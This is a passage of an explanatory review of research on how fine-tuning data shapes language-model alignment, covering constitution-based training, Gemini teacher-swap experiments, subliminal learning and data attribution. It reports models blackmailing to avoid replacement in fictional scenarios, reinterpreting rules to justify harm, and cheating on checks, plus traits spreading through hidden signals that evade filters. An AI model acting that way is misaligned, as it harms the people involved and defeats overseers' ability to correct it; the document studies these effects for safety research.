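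The advantage was large for one model and modest for the other. The team varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, and the documents helped most when there were few. With many, demonstrations that included reasoning brought Qwen3-32B's misalignment rate near zero without the documents, so enough good demonstrations can sometimes replace them.

The spec dealt directly with the motives the test was designed to provoke, so these results show that teaching a model about self-preservation can change how it acts when someone threatens to replace it. They are weaker evidence on whether teaching general good principles would have the same effect.

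### A trial on Gemini

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted both methods to a larger commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, in 2026. They wrote a short list of desirable traits and generated two kinds of data from it. One consisted of documents, such as Reddit threads and research papers, that described Gemini as having these traits. The other consisted of single-turn conversations in which the assistant displayed them, usually while giving advice about a difficult situation. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers with the relevant trait in its system prompt, then refined them in a separate conversation. (A student can also inherit traits from its teacher that nobody put on such a list.)

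The team chose four safety tests that differed from the training data:

- a therapy conversation in which another model plays a client with delusions and tries to get the assistant to confirm them
- tasks in which an agent can meet its performance targets by breaking a constraint
- the scenarios in which an agent faces a threat to its goals or its independence
- a five-turn conversation in which an auditing model adapts its pressure to make the assistant violate a trait

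Training on the demonstration conversations improved results on all four tests, with gains from mild to significant. Training on the documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the gains from the conversations. The conversations were therefore more reliable, even in multi-turn and agentic settings they did not cover.

Early versions of the model trained on the documents could list the right values when asked but did not reliably act on them. They also often lost other abilities, and the team needed many weeks to get good results from this kind of training. The team thinks it helped to start from a pretrained checkpoint rather than one that had already learned to hold conversations.

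To teach the model not to rush ahead, the team wrote examples in which it asked for clarification of vague requests. The model then asked for clarification even of "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but together they fitted the rule "always ask". The team now use a language model to look for patterns across many examples, and they mix the new demonstrations with ordinary ones. Without the ordinary ones, the model sometimes became worse at using tools, and an agent that can no longer use a tool can appear to have refused to do something harmful.

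### Did the reasons make the difference?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that "the reasons matter more than the actions". Their data convincingly show that two sets of correct actions can have very different effects, but the sets differed in more than their reasons.

The ordinary refusals came from the model's own responses, so they contained mostly text that was already probable under the model and added little to the loss. Sonnet 4 resisted the honeypots 78% of the time before training, and if it did about as well on the synthetic scenarios, the filter removed only about a fifth of its responses. Responses written with extra instructions, or rewritten using the constitution, contain more text that the model would not have written by itself. The model might therefore have learned more from them even if the new text had been something other than ethical reasoning.

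The final rewriting step in the advice pipeline adds principles, but it could also make an answer clearer, more attentive to the user's situation or better at finding a safe alternative. A more direct test would remove the explanations from the rewritten answers, leave the recommendations unchanged, and train on both versions. DeepMind's team found critique and rewriting to be the most important stage for quality, and recommends spending money on the best models there. This finding fits with the benefit coming from either the added principles or the other improvements.

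The model may also learn to write out reasons as a habit. Extended thinking, the model's private reasoning before an answer, was switched off in all these datasets, so the ethical reasoning was part of the visible response that the model learned to imitate. After training on the advice set, Sonnet 4 responded to the blackmail scenario by listing five options, considering what was wrong with each, and choosing to comply with its shutdown. It may have learned to stop and compare its options before acting, much as students in the mathematics experiments seem to have learned how to organise a solution. This habit would be useful, but a model could have it without holding the principles.

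Li and colleagues tested the effect of reasons more directly by writing three specs with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added explanations of the values behind them, and the third added detailed subrules of the same length as the explanations. Both additions reduced misalignment, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting rules to justify harm. For example, a model might describe its own deletion as an irreversible action that its rules tell it to prevent. In Qwen2.5-32B, this kind of reasoning fell from 20% with rules alone to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

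In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found little benefit from giving reasons to a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. They trained three versions of the model on the same five rules, with either no reasons, the constitution's reasons, or a justification based on American interests. After training with documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning, the version with the American justification took harmful actions in the agentic tests about as often as the original model, and the other two did so somewhat more often. When the team then rewarded all three versions for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, they became about equally harmful.

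These models also used their knowledge of the rules to argue that the rules did not apply. They did this before 92% of their harmful answers, for instance by reasoning that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same reinforcement learning, did so before 34% of its harmful answers. The experiment used one model and one training run per constitution, and "do no harm, because America needs the world's trust" is a rather poor reason for avoiding harm. These results don't refute those on Claude, but they show that adding just any reason to a rule is not enough.

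A model can also improve broadly without imitating examples that give reasons. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour well beyond the domains used for training.

The measurements also have limits. Anthropic wrote the constitution, generated the data with Claude, designed the tests and graded its own models, and its held-out check was an older version of its own assessment. It also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test. But Kutasov and colleagues say that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on scenarios built to resemble that test, so those two models' scores are weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

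The scenarios are now public, so the pretraining data of newer models may include text about them. Anthropic avoided this in its experiments by using models whose pretraining ended before it published the scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small replication in which four recent models from three companies took the harmful action in none of 48 runs, even without special prompting. It concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues also say that a score of 0% does not guarantee safety in other situations.

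### Why demonstrations are still needed

The successful advice set also consists of demonstrations, and the model learned from it by ordinary SFT. Anthropic's result therefore supports including good reasoning in demonstrations rather than abandoning them.

Demonstrations can also teach more than the cases they cover. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes a model that was first trained only to be helpful, then fine-tuned on safety examples about harassment and illegal activity. The model became safer in other categories too, including some that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. A version trained on consequentialist examples came to agree more with consequentialist moral views than with duty-based ones, so the examples conveyed some of the outlook behind them.

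Training on documents has worked less well without demonstrations of safe conduct. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well and explained why. A second copy was trained on documents about AIs that behaved badly, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. The first copy gave better answers to multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but the three were indistinguishable in agentic tests. These results may differ from Anthropic's partly because the documents described fictional scenarios rather than the model's own constitution. The lack of demonstrations is another likely reason.

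*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested how documents and demonstrations interact in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a fairness charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them were then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had trained on the profit documents. This repeats the cheese result at a much larger scale.

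The team then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model that had been trained on 190 million tokens about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time, which is roughly what the odds equation for underspecified demonstrations predicts. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter as readily as before, so a developer could not have detected the change by asking about its principles.

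Rules that appeared only in the documents also had a weak effect. The charter had seven clauses, and in another experiment the demonstrations illustrated five of them. Models learned those five almost perfectly whether or not they had read about the charter. Reading about it raised GLM-4.5-Air's success on the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses only in general terms, without worked examples. In an experiment with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning went on, perhaps because hundreds of sample programs never used them.

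Baines and colleagues mostly trained each model once, on artificial tasks, and they expect that frontier developers have better methods. But their results agree with the developers' on one point. Anthropic's impression is that teaching principles and demonstrating the behaviour together works best, and in Li and colleagues' experiments neither documents alone nor demonstrations without reasoning worked nearly as well as the two combined. Documents can settle what a set of examples leaves open, but a few examples that contradict them can undo the effect. A developer who writes a careful constitution therefore still has to check the demonstrations, including those collected for other purposes, for any that contradict it.

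## What developers' own pipelines show

Most of the experiments so far used small models or datasets built for the experiment. A commercial model learns from a large mixture of demonstrations and then goes through a long stage of reinforcement learning, which could undo what the demonstrations taught it. Google DeepMind measured how much of its Gemini models' behavior is already present when SFT ends, then tried to trace some of their odder traits to the training data.

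### Gemini before and after reinforcement learning

For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a post from 2026, the company's interpretability team took the versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining. They fine-tuned these on Gemini's usual mixture of demonstrations, stopped there, and compared the results with the production models. The comparison used:

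- ODCV, a benchmark in which an agent can meet its targets by breaking a constraint
- single-prompt dilemmas adapted from Petri, an automated auditing tool, with a model judge counting wrong decisions and signs that the model knew it was in a test
- harmful prompts, and harmless ones that look harmful, to count unsafe answers and needless refusals
- a programming task in which the model must optimise an algorithm against a timing script that it can't edit, with a judge counting attempts to cheat
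- 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, with judges looking for various behaviours in the models' thoughts and answers

The team call the two sets of scores "remarkably similar", which they had not expected. They conclude that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour, and they plan to focus their own interventions on SFT. They do not claim this holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

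One reader of the post suggested that Google's safety training by reinforcement learning may be weak, in which case the result is little evidence of what that stage can do. The same reader thought the dilemmas might not test the properties that reinforcement learning changes. Another asked how much of the effect comes from pretraining alone, which the comparison can't show. A third asked whether "SFT" included training on the outputs of a model with special instructions in its system prompt, since the term would then cover many methods of shaping character.

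The judges' mistakes can also make two models look more alike than they are. The team say that many of the behaviours flagged in the user logs are probably false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of responses, true rates of 0.1% and 0.3% show up as about 2.1% and 2.3%, so a threefold difference looks like a difference of about 10%.

Some support comes from outside Google. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that models' stances on value-laden questions shifted early in SFT and changed little during later preference training. Models trained on WildChat ended up with different values from those trained on Alpaca, although developers normally use both datasets to teach instruction-following. But Reflection's work on Beam showed that reinforcement learning can make a misbehaviour grow or shrink depending on the reward, so the Gemini result probably depends on what Google rewarded. Teacher models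 may also have acquired their habits through reinforcement learning and passed them on through SFT.

### Exchanging the teacher

A developer who finds a bad trait after SFT will naturally want to delete the demonstrations that show it. Google DeepMind report in a follow-up post that this often works surprisingly poorly. To find out why, they studied three traits that Gemini had after SFT alone:

- Date confusion: the model doubts that it is really 2026. The test asks it to summarise 800 documents dated 2026.
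- Blackmail: the model blackmails someone in a modified version of the fictional company scenario, which the team call highly contrived.
- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. A judge rates the intensity from 0 to 10.

Their method keeps the prompts fixed and changes who answers them:

1. Choose a second training pipeline whose finished model lacks the traits. The team used that of Olmo 3, an open model with public training data.
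2. Draw 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data.
3. Collect several sets of responses to those prompts. One set was Olmo's original data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The team generated the others with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.
4. Train the pretrained-only Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately, and test each resulting model for the traits.
5. If a trait appears only with Gemini's responses, mix Gemini's and Olmo's responses in different ways to find out which ones matter.

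If a trait appeared no matter which teacher wrote the responses, the likely cause would be pretraining or a gap in the prompts' coverage. If it appeared with only one teacher, that teacher's responses must have caused it, because nothing else differed.

Student models' scores for date confusion and blackmail tended to rise and fall with those of the teacher models whose responses they were trained on. Both behaviors persisted when Gemini 3 Flash was trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not when it was trained on Olmo's. The results with Kimi's and GLM's responses fit the same pattern. However, students were less confused about dates than their teachers and blackmailed more often.

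Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, whichever teacher model answered them. Pretraining seems to matter too, since a pretrained Olmo model scored much lower on negative emotion than a pretrained Gemini model after training on the same data. The team don't know whether Gemini's prompts provoke frustrated responses that the student copies, or fail to show the student how to stay calm.

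Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often than the other students did, but it was the least likely to use the opportunity once it had noticed. Its low rate of blackmail therefore probably wasn't just due to limited capability. Limited capability probably does explain why Olmo 3 itself never blackmailed anyone, because it almost never noticed the opportunity.

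### Exchanging responses and dropping prompts

The team then replaced responses at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses. The blackmail results were noisier, but blackmail seemed to appear with fewer Gemini responses.

Next they guessed which prompts might matter most. A model judge picked out 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date, and 540 for which either response involved role-play. The team exchanged or dropped only these prompts, and tested for date confusion in one case and blackmail in the other. Both traits gave the same result:

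| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Present |
| Dropped | Olmo's responses | Absent |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's responses | Present |

5% to 7% of the responses were enough to create or remove the trait, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

Coverage may explain this. A student trained on another teacher's responses to the 734 prompts involving dates learns a different way to handle them. If those prompts are deleted instead, the student handles dates in whatever way best fits the other 9,266 responses, which all came from a model that gets dates wrong.

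The odds equation for underspecified demonstrations shows how large the difference could be. Suppose each of the 9,460 Gemini responses without role-play is 0.1% more probable from a character that would blackmail than from one that wouldn't. No reviewer would notice such a small difference, but together the responses multiply the odds by 1.001⁹⁴⁶⁰, or about 13,000. Dropping the 540 role-play prompts doesn't change that figure. If another teacher answers them instead, and each new response multiplies the odds by 0.98, the total falls from 13,000 to about 0.23, so the blackmailer is now the less likely of the two. (These numbers are invented.)

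The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to play a part, and that students pick up this tendency from ordinary role-play. But role-play can't be the only source of the blackmail. Swapping responses in almost any of the other subsets also affected blackmail, though none of them affected date confusion more than expected from their size. For example, blackmail increased when the team used Gemini's responses for just 89 safety prompts that one of the models had refused, and Olmo's responses for everything else.

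### A replication with open models

An informal replication outside Google tested similar traits with publicly available models. A teacher model with a known trait answered 20,000 prompts from Olmo 3's distribution, and a student from a different model family trained on the answers.

For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run, and the student was Nemotron 3 Super, a chat model with 120 billion parameters.

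| Training data for Nemotron 3 Super | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's responses | 25.8% |
| 844 role-play prompts dropped | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B instead | 8.7% |

This closely matches the Gemini result. But the same responses produced almost no blackmail in a smaller student, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, so the trait doesn't always transfer.

Negative emotion passed from Gemma 3 27B to the Qwen student even after a judge removed every response in which it detected the slightest trace of it. Repeated passes with the judge roughly doubled the number of responses removed, from 1,011 to 1,988, but lowered the student's average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10. Most of the student's distress was mild. A student trained on Llama's responses showed less distress, so the choice of teacher mattered here, unlike in Google's experiment.

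The third trait was denying documented facts about subjects the Chinese government censors. A classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 responses from a censored Qwen model as touching on such subjects. A Llama student trained without those four still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% for Llama before this training. When the training data also included 660 questions about China with honest answers from Gemma, the figure fell to about 5%. Responses about politics in general may have carried the trait, so the classifier may have covered too narrow a subject.

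Date confusion has been harder to reproduce. In the replication, none of the Google models tested, including Gemini 3 Flash, showed it, so the test was probably too weak to detect it. A reader also told Google DeepMind that they had found it in Gemma models, but not much more often than in Qwen.

### Which explanations survive

Google DeepMind started with seven explanations for the failure of filtering. The evidence so far bears on them unequally.

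| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter | Still plausible. Stricter filtering helped little in the replication. |
| Subliminal learning: data carries the trait without any related content | Weakened, because teacher and student began with different weights. |
| The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts what pretraining taught it about Gemini | Weakened, because the three traits behaved differently. |
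| The responses as a whole suggest a character that has the trait | Still plausible. The smooth effect of random mixing supports it a little. |
| The prompts leave the behaviour underspecified | Can't explain why date confusion and blackmail depend on the teacher. Possible for negative emotion. |
| Certain prompts have a bad effect whoever answers them | The same. |
| Pretraining has fixed the trait | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail, which other teachers' responses removed. |

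The replication also counts against the idea that the student gives negative answers because it identifies as a Google model. Removing every response that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names stopped the Qwen student from identifying as Gemma, but its answers stayed just as negative.

The two strongest remaining explanations for date confusion and blackmail are hard to tell apart. A response in which the writer plays a part a little too eagerly is a mild example of the trait, and also slight evidence about the writer's character.

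### Subliminal learning

In the Gemini experiments, the responses that mattered most were at least related to the trait, but traits can also pass through unrelated data. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published the full study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every output that contained anything except numbers and punctuation. They then trained a second copy of the same model on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt, and asked it for its favourite animal. It chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Numbers generated without the owl prompt had no such effect.

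Cloud and colleagues repeated this with a misaligned teacher, a GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of normal teachers. They also had the same teacher write reasoning for school mathematics problems, and kept only traces that had correct answers and showed no sign of misalignment. The student trained on these gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with under 1% for the controls. Correct solutions from a misaligned teacher can therefore make a student worse, and checking the answers would not reveal the problem. Cloud and colleagues also read many of the examples and had language models look for the hidden traits, but neither method reliably found them.

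The effect generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Training Qwen2.5 on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not pass on a preference. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI built both from the same checkpoint.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let J be the matrix that describes how a model's outputs on the number prompts change when its weights change slightly. The teacher's training moves its weights by Δ, which changes its number outputs by JΔ. A student with the same starting weights takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, which moves its own weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is

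Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher, and normally moves partly in the same direction, whatever the prompts are about.

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, a and b. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. Training the teacher to like owls raises b by 1, which also raises its number output by 1. The student is trained only on the number output, and the easiest way to match it exactly is to raise both weights by 0.5, which also gives the student half of the teacher's added liking for owls. If the student were a different model whose number output was a − b, matching the same numbers would lower b, and the student would like owls less.

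Cloud and colleagues' theorem covers only a single small training step, whereas real student models take thousands and learn from sampled text. The researchers also acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex traits can transfer. In that study, a teacher model learned an arbitrary mapping from 50,000 examples and then answered ordinary Alpaca prompts, and a student trained on those answers acquired some of the same ability.

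### A single direction in the model's activations

The calculation doesn't explain why some animals transfer and others don't. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of the effect to a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers that one adds to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They calculated the teacher's vector as

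v = average of (activations with the owl prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

where the average covers many number prompts. Adding v to a model that had no owl prompt produced number sequences that passed on the preference. When the researchers kept the owl prompt but removed v while the teacher was writing, the preference hardly transferred at all. Training on the numbers also shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as v, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired preference.

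A vector like this makes the model talk more about owls and slightly changes which digits it picks. A filter removes the talk about owls but leaves the digits. The student can predict those digits better by adding the same vector to its own activations, which also gives it the preference for owls. In a different model, the digits and the preference are not linked in the same way, so learning the digits does not transfer the preference. The account also predicts that traits steering cannot produce will not transfer. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering could not make the model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those preferences transferred. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites other work showing that most of the signal is in a few tokens, at the points where teachers with different traits would choose differently.

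Blank and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector doesn't explain the whole effect, and they mostly studied teachers whose trait came from a system prompt.

It is unclear how much developers should worry. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect only with LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The size of the correction depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, a student said "wolf" 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original 8.9%. Blank and colleagues likewise saw no transfer of preferences in three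 models when they trained all the weights. It is unclear whether either result applies to OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### Why this does not readily explain Gemini

Google DeepMind gives two reasons to doubt that subliminal learning passed date confusion and blackmail to Gemini 3 Flash. The teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had different initial weights from the student, and students blackmailed more than their teachers, which simple copying would not produce.

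The experiment with subsets suggests another reason. Exchanging the 7% of responses that mention dates removed the date confusion, while exchanging a random 7% reduced it only slightly, so the signal does not seem to be spread over all the responses regardless of subject.

The Gemini result may also involve some hidden signal. Cloud and colleagues found that such a signal can pass between models whose weights differ if the models behave alike at the start, and two models from one company may be more alike than most. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which traits crossed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as Olmo's do. Still, the role of dates and role-play suggests that the visible content of the responses accounts for much of the result.

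### Repeated rounds of training

If student models inherit traits from their teachers, a trait might grow stronger as each model writes demonstrations for the next. Developers already train models this way, as Reflection did with Beam.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits, including sycophancy, hostility to humanity, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone. They fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples to give it one trait, then had it answer requests for advice. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers and repeated the process.

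With SFT, traits mostly persisted or faded. The mystical tone stayed about as strong for 20 rounds when there was enough data. This is worrying because a trait that lost a tenth of its strength each round would be down to 12% of its original strength by then.

Traits rarely grew, and small changes to the setup could prevent the growth. Superstitious optimism grew in a run that began with 24 examples but faded almost to nothing in one that began with 26. Ten repeats of the 24-example run with different random seeds all failed to reproduce the growth. When traits did grow, the answers usually deteriorated, and the most optimistic model ended up writing mainly lucky emojis.

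Traits grew much more reliably with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. In that experiment, each round continued from the previous round's model and treated that model's responses as better than the original model's, so the training kept pushing in the same direction. Starting each round from the original model mostly prevented the growth.

Roe and colleagues used small datasets, Qwen and Llama models, and only 12 test questions per trait. They deliberately gave the models obvious traits and did no filtering between rounds. Their results suggest that when a developer uses SFT alone, a slight flaw is unlikely to grow rapidly or go away.

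### What this means for checking a training set

Outcome, process and normative correctness are properties of a single demonstration. A set of demonstrations can pass every check on all three and still give the student a trait that the developer would reject, because the trait shows only in slight differences, across thousands of responses, from what another teacher would have written. The reasoning traces from the misaligned teacher are the clearest case, since each one had a right answer and passed the filter.

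A developer therefore needs to know who or what wrote the demonstrations as well as what they contain. Cloud and colleagues recommend checking where models and training data come from as part of safety evaluations. If a teacher model is known to blackmail, flatter or deny facts, its correct answers on other subjects are suspect too, particularly when the student model started from the same weights.

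The more direct check is to train a student on the set and test it, preferably alongside a second student trained on another teacher's responses to the same prompts. This can be cheap on a small scale. In the open replication, generating 20,000 responses with Gemma 3 27B cost about $3, and training the Qwen student on them cost about $30. But a small student can fail to pick up a trait that a larger one would, as happened with blackmail.

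This evidence is still limited. Google's two posts are informal updates about one family of models, and the team swapped teachers only on Olmo's prompts, so they haven't shown which examples in Gemini's own mixture cause its traits. They found the date and role-play subsets by guessing, and a trait with a less obvious source might take many more training runs to trace. The method also needs a teacher that lacks the trait, so it won't work if every available teacher has it, perhaps because they learned from one another's outputs.

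## Deleting, replacing and correcting bad examples

Once a test student shows a bad trait, the developer has to find the examples responsible and decide whether to delete, replace or correct them. This decision can matter more than finding the examples, because changing an example sometimes helps when deleting it does not.

### How attribution ranks examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. The direct way to find out is to delete one example, train again and compare, but a set of 10,000 examples would need 10,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* gives it in this form:

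influence of example z on behaviour φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

φ measures the behaviour, such as the probability the model assigns to a set of misaligned answers, and ℓ(z) is the loss on the example. ∇ℓ(z) lists how much that loss would rise if each of the model's weights increased slightly, and the formula has a minus sign because training moves the weights in the opposite direction. ∇φ is the same kind of list for the behaviour. H describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. The weights shift less where the curvature is high, because moving them would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. The formula estimates how far the weights would shift if this example counted slightly more, and how much that shift would strengthen the behaviour.

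Suppose a model has two weights, and raising either by one unit strengthens the behaviour by one unit. Example A's gradient pushes the first weight up with magnitude 4, and example B's pushes the second up with magnitude 2. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, A's influence is 4/4 = 1 and B's is 2/1 = 2, so B ranks first. A method that ignored the curvature matrix H would rank A first.

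For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it, often with EK-FAC. Gradient similarity leaves H out and measures only whether the example and the behaviour push the weights in similar directions.

A probe takes even less compute. It is a direction in the model's internal activations that separates, for instance, malicious text from ordinary text, and an example scores highly if the model's activations on it point that way. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) derives this score from an influence function by replacing H and some other matrices with the identity matrix and leaving out a comparison with what the model would have written anyway. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the probe and 1,161 seconds with influence functions. The omitted comparison has some value because an example the model could have written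 itself teaches it little. Developers can also use a judge or safety classifier to check each example without looking at the model's internals.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of these methods on seven models and found little agreement between rankings based on gradients, internal states, text embeddings and shared words. A ranking is therefore only a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing the top-ranked examples and retraining the model.

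Before comparing deletion with correction, Epifano tested methods for predicting how deleting groups of 685 examples would change the probability of 71 misaligned answers. The best method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the actual changes on the ten groups used to develop it, but −0.05 on 20 new groups. The test was hard because random groups contain similar amounts of bad advice and 67 of the 71 answers were to the same question.

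### Where deletion worked

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post from July 2026, Rosser and Lee first checked their methods on an easy case. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, and used each ranking of the examples to delete half of the mixture.

| Ranking used for deletion | Bad examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
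|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0.0% |

The judge missed 163 bad examples, but they made up less than 3% of the remaining examples, and the retrained model gave no misaligned answers. Kowal and colleagues also reduced misalignment by deleting the top-ranked examples from mixtures that were half bad and half benign.

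Deletion did much less in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, where every training example was bad. A model trained on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Deleting the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered this to about 40%, while deleting a random fifth hardly changed it. Deleting the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%, so the scores did help distinguish more harmful examples from less harmful ones. But training on a random 5% of the set, or 295 examples, caused about as much misalignment as training on all of it. A developer could therefore delete most of the bad examples and still leave enough to cause misalignment. The scores also worked best on the model that had produced them, so a developer can't rely on a model that needs less compute to do the ranking.

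Ordinary training data is a harder test because nobody has planted the bad examples. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that predicts misalignment from a training set and deletes the examples it flags as responsible. On UltraChat, deleting them often reduced misalignment on a multiple-choice test. In audits of GPT-4.1 with Petri, training increased misalignment by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, but the error bars overlapped.

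*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) found a clearer case in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers had not planted anything. After preference training, the model complied with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. In many of the responsible examples, the preferred response was a harmful answer and the rejected one was a refusal. Deleting the 30,000 pairs that a probe ranked highest, out of about 378,000, cut the rate of harmful responses from 7.6% to 2.9%.

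Some of the models that wrote the preferred responses were heavily over-represented among the pairs the probe ranked highest. Deleting every pair from the four worst models lowered the rate to 2.3%, or to 1.2% when a variant of the probe chose the four. When a few teacher models supply most of the bad examples, deleting everything they wrote may work better than judging the examples one by one.

### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

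Rosser and Lee then tried to remove behaviours that OLMo 3, a newer model in the same family, acquires from its ordinary SFT data. They chose seven:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

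To limit the compute needed for retraining, they used about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data, and trained a LoRA adapter on the pre-SFT 7-billion-parameter model. For each behaviour, they ranked all the examples by several methods, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and compared the results with those from deleting the same number at random.

Only refusal responded reliably to targeted deletion. For the other six behaviours, the rankings generally did no better than chance. About 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the top 10% for that behaviour did not make the model say it less. (A probe did seem to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant.)

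When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, it still learned to present both sides and lean liberal. It did not learn to refuse, but refusal returned when they added the examples that the judge or probe had ranked highest for it. They suggest that most of the behaviours belong to an assistant character that the model had already learned in earlier training. If they are right, almost any SFT data brings out that character and its habits, while refusal has to be taught with particular examples. Consistent with this explanation, deletion worked somewhat better when SFT started from an earlier checkpoint, which had seen less assistant-like text. They also raise the possibility that many examples each contribute a little to the behaviour.

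Changing the examples didn't always work either. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from the whole training set, and the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. Their result is uncertain, because one reader reported that a quick attempt to repeat the experiment did reduce bold text.

The experiment was also much smaller than real SFT. Only 49% of the retrained model's responses were at all usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. A fully trained model may depend more on its SFT examples for these habits. Still, the same methods worked on the financial mixture, so poor rankings alone are unlikely to explain the failures.

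### Attribution against subliminal learning

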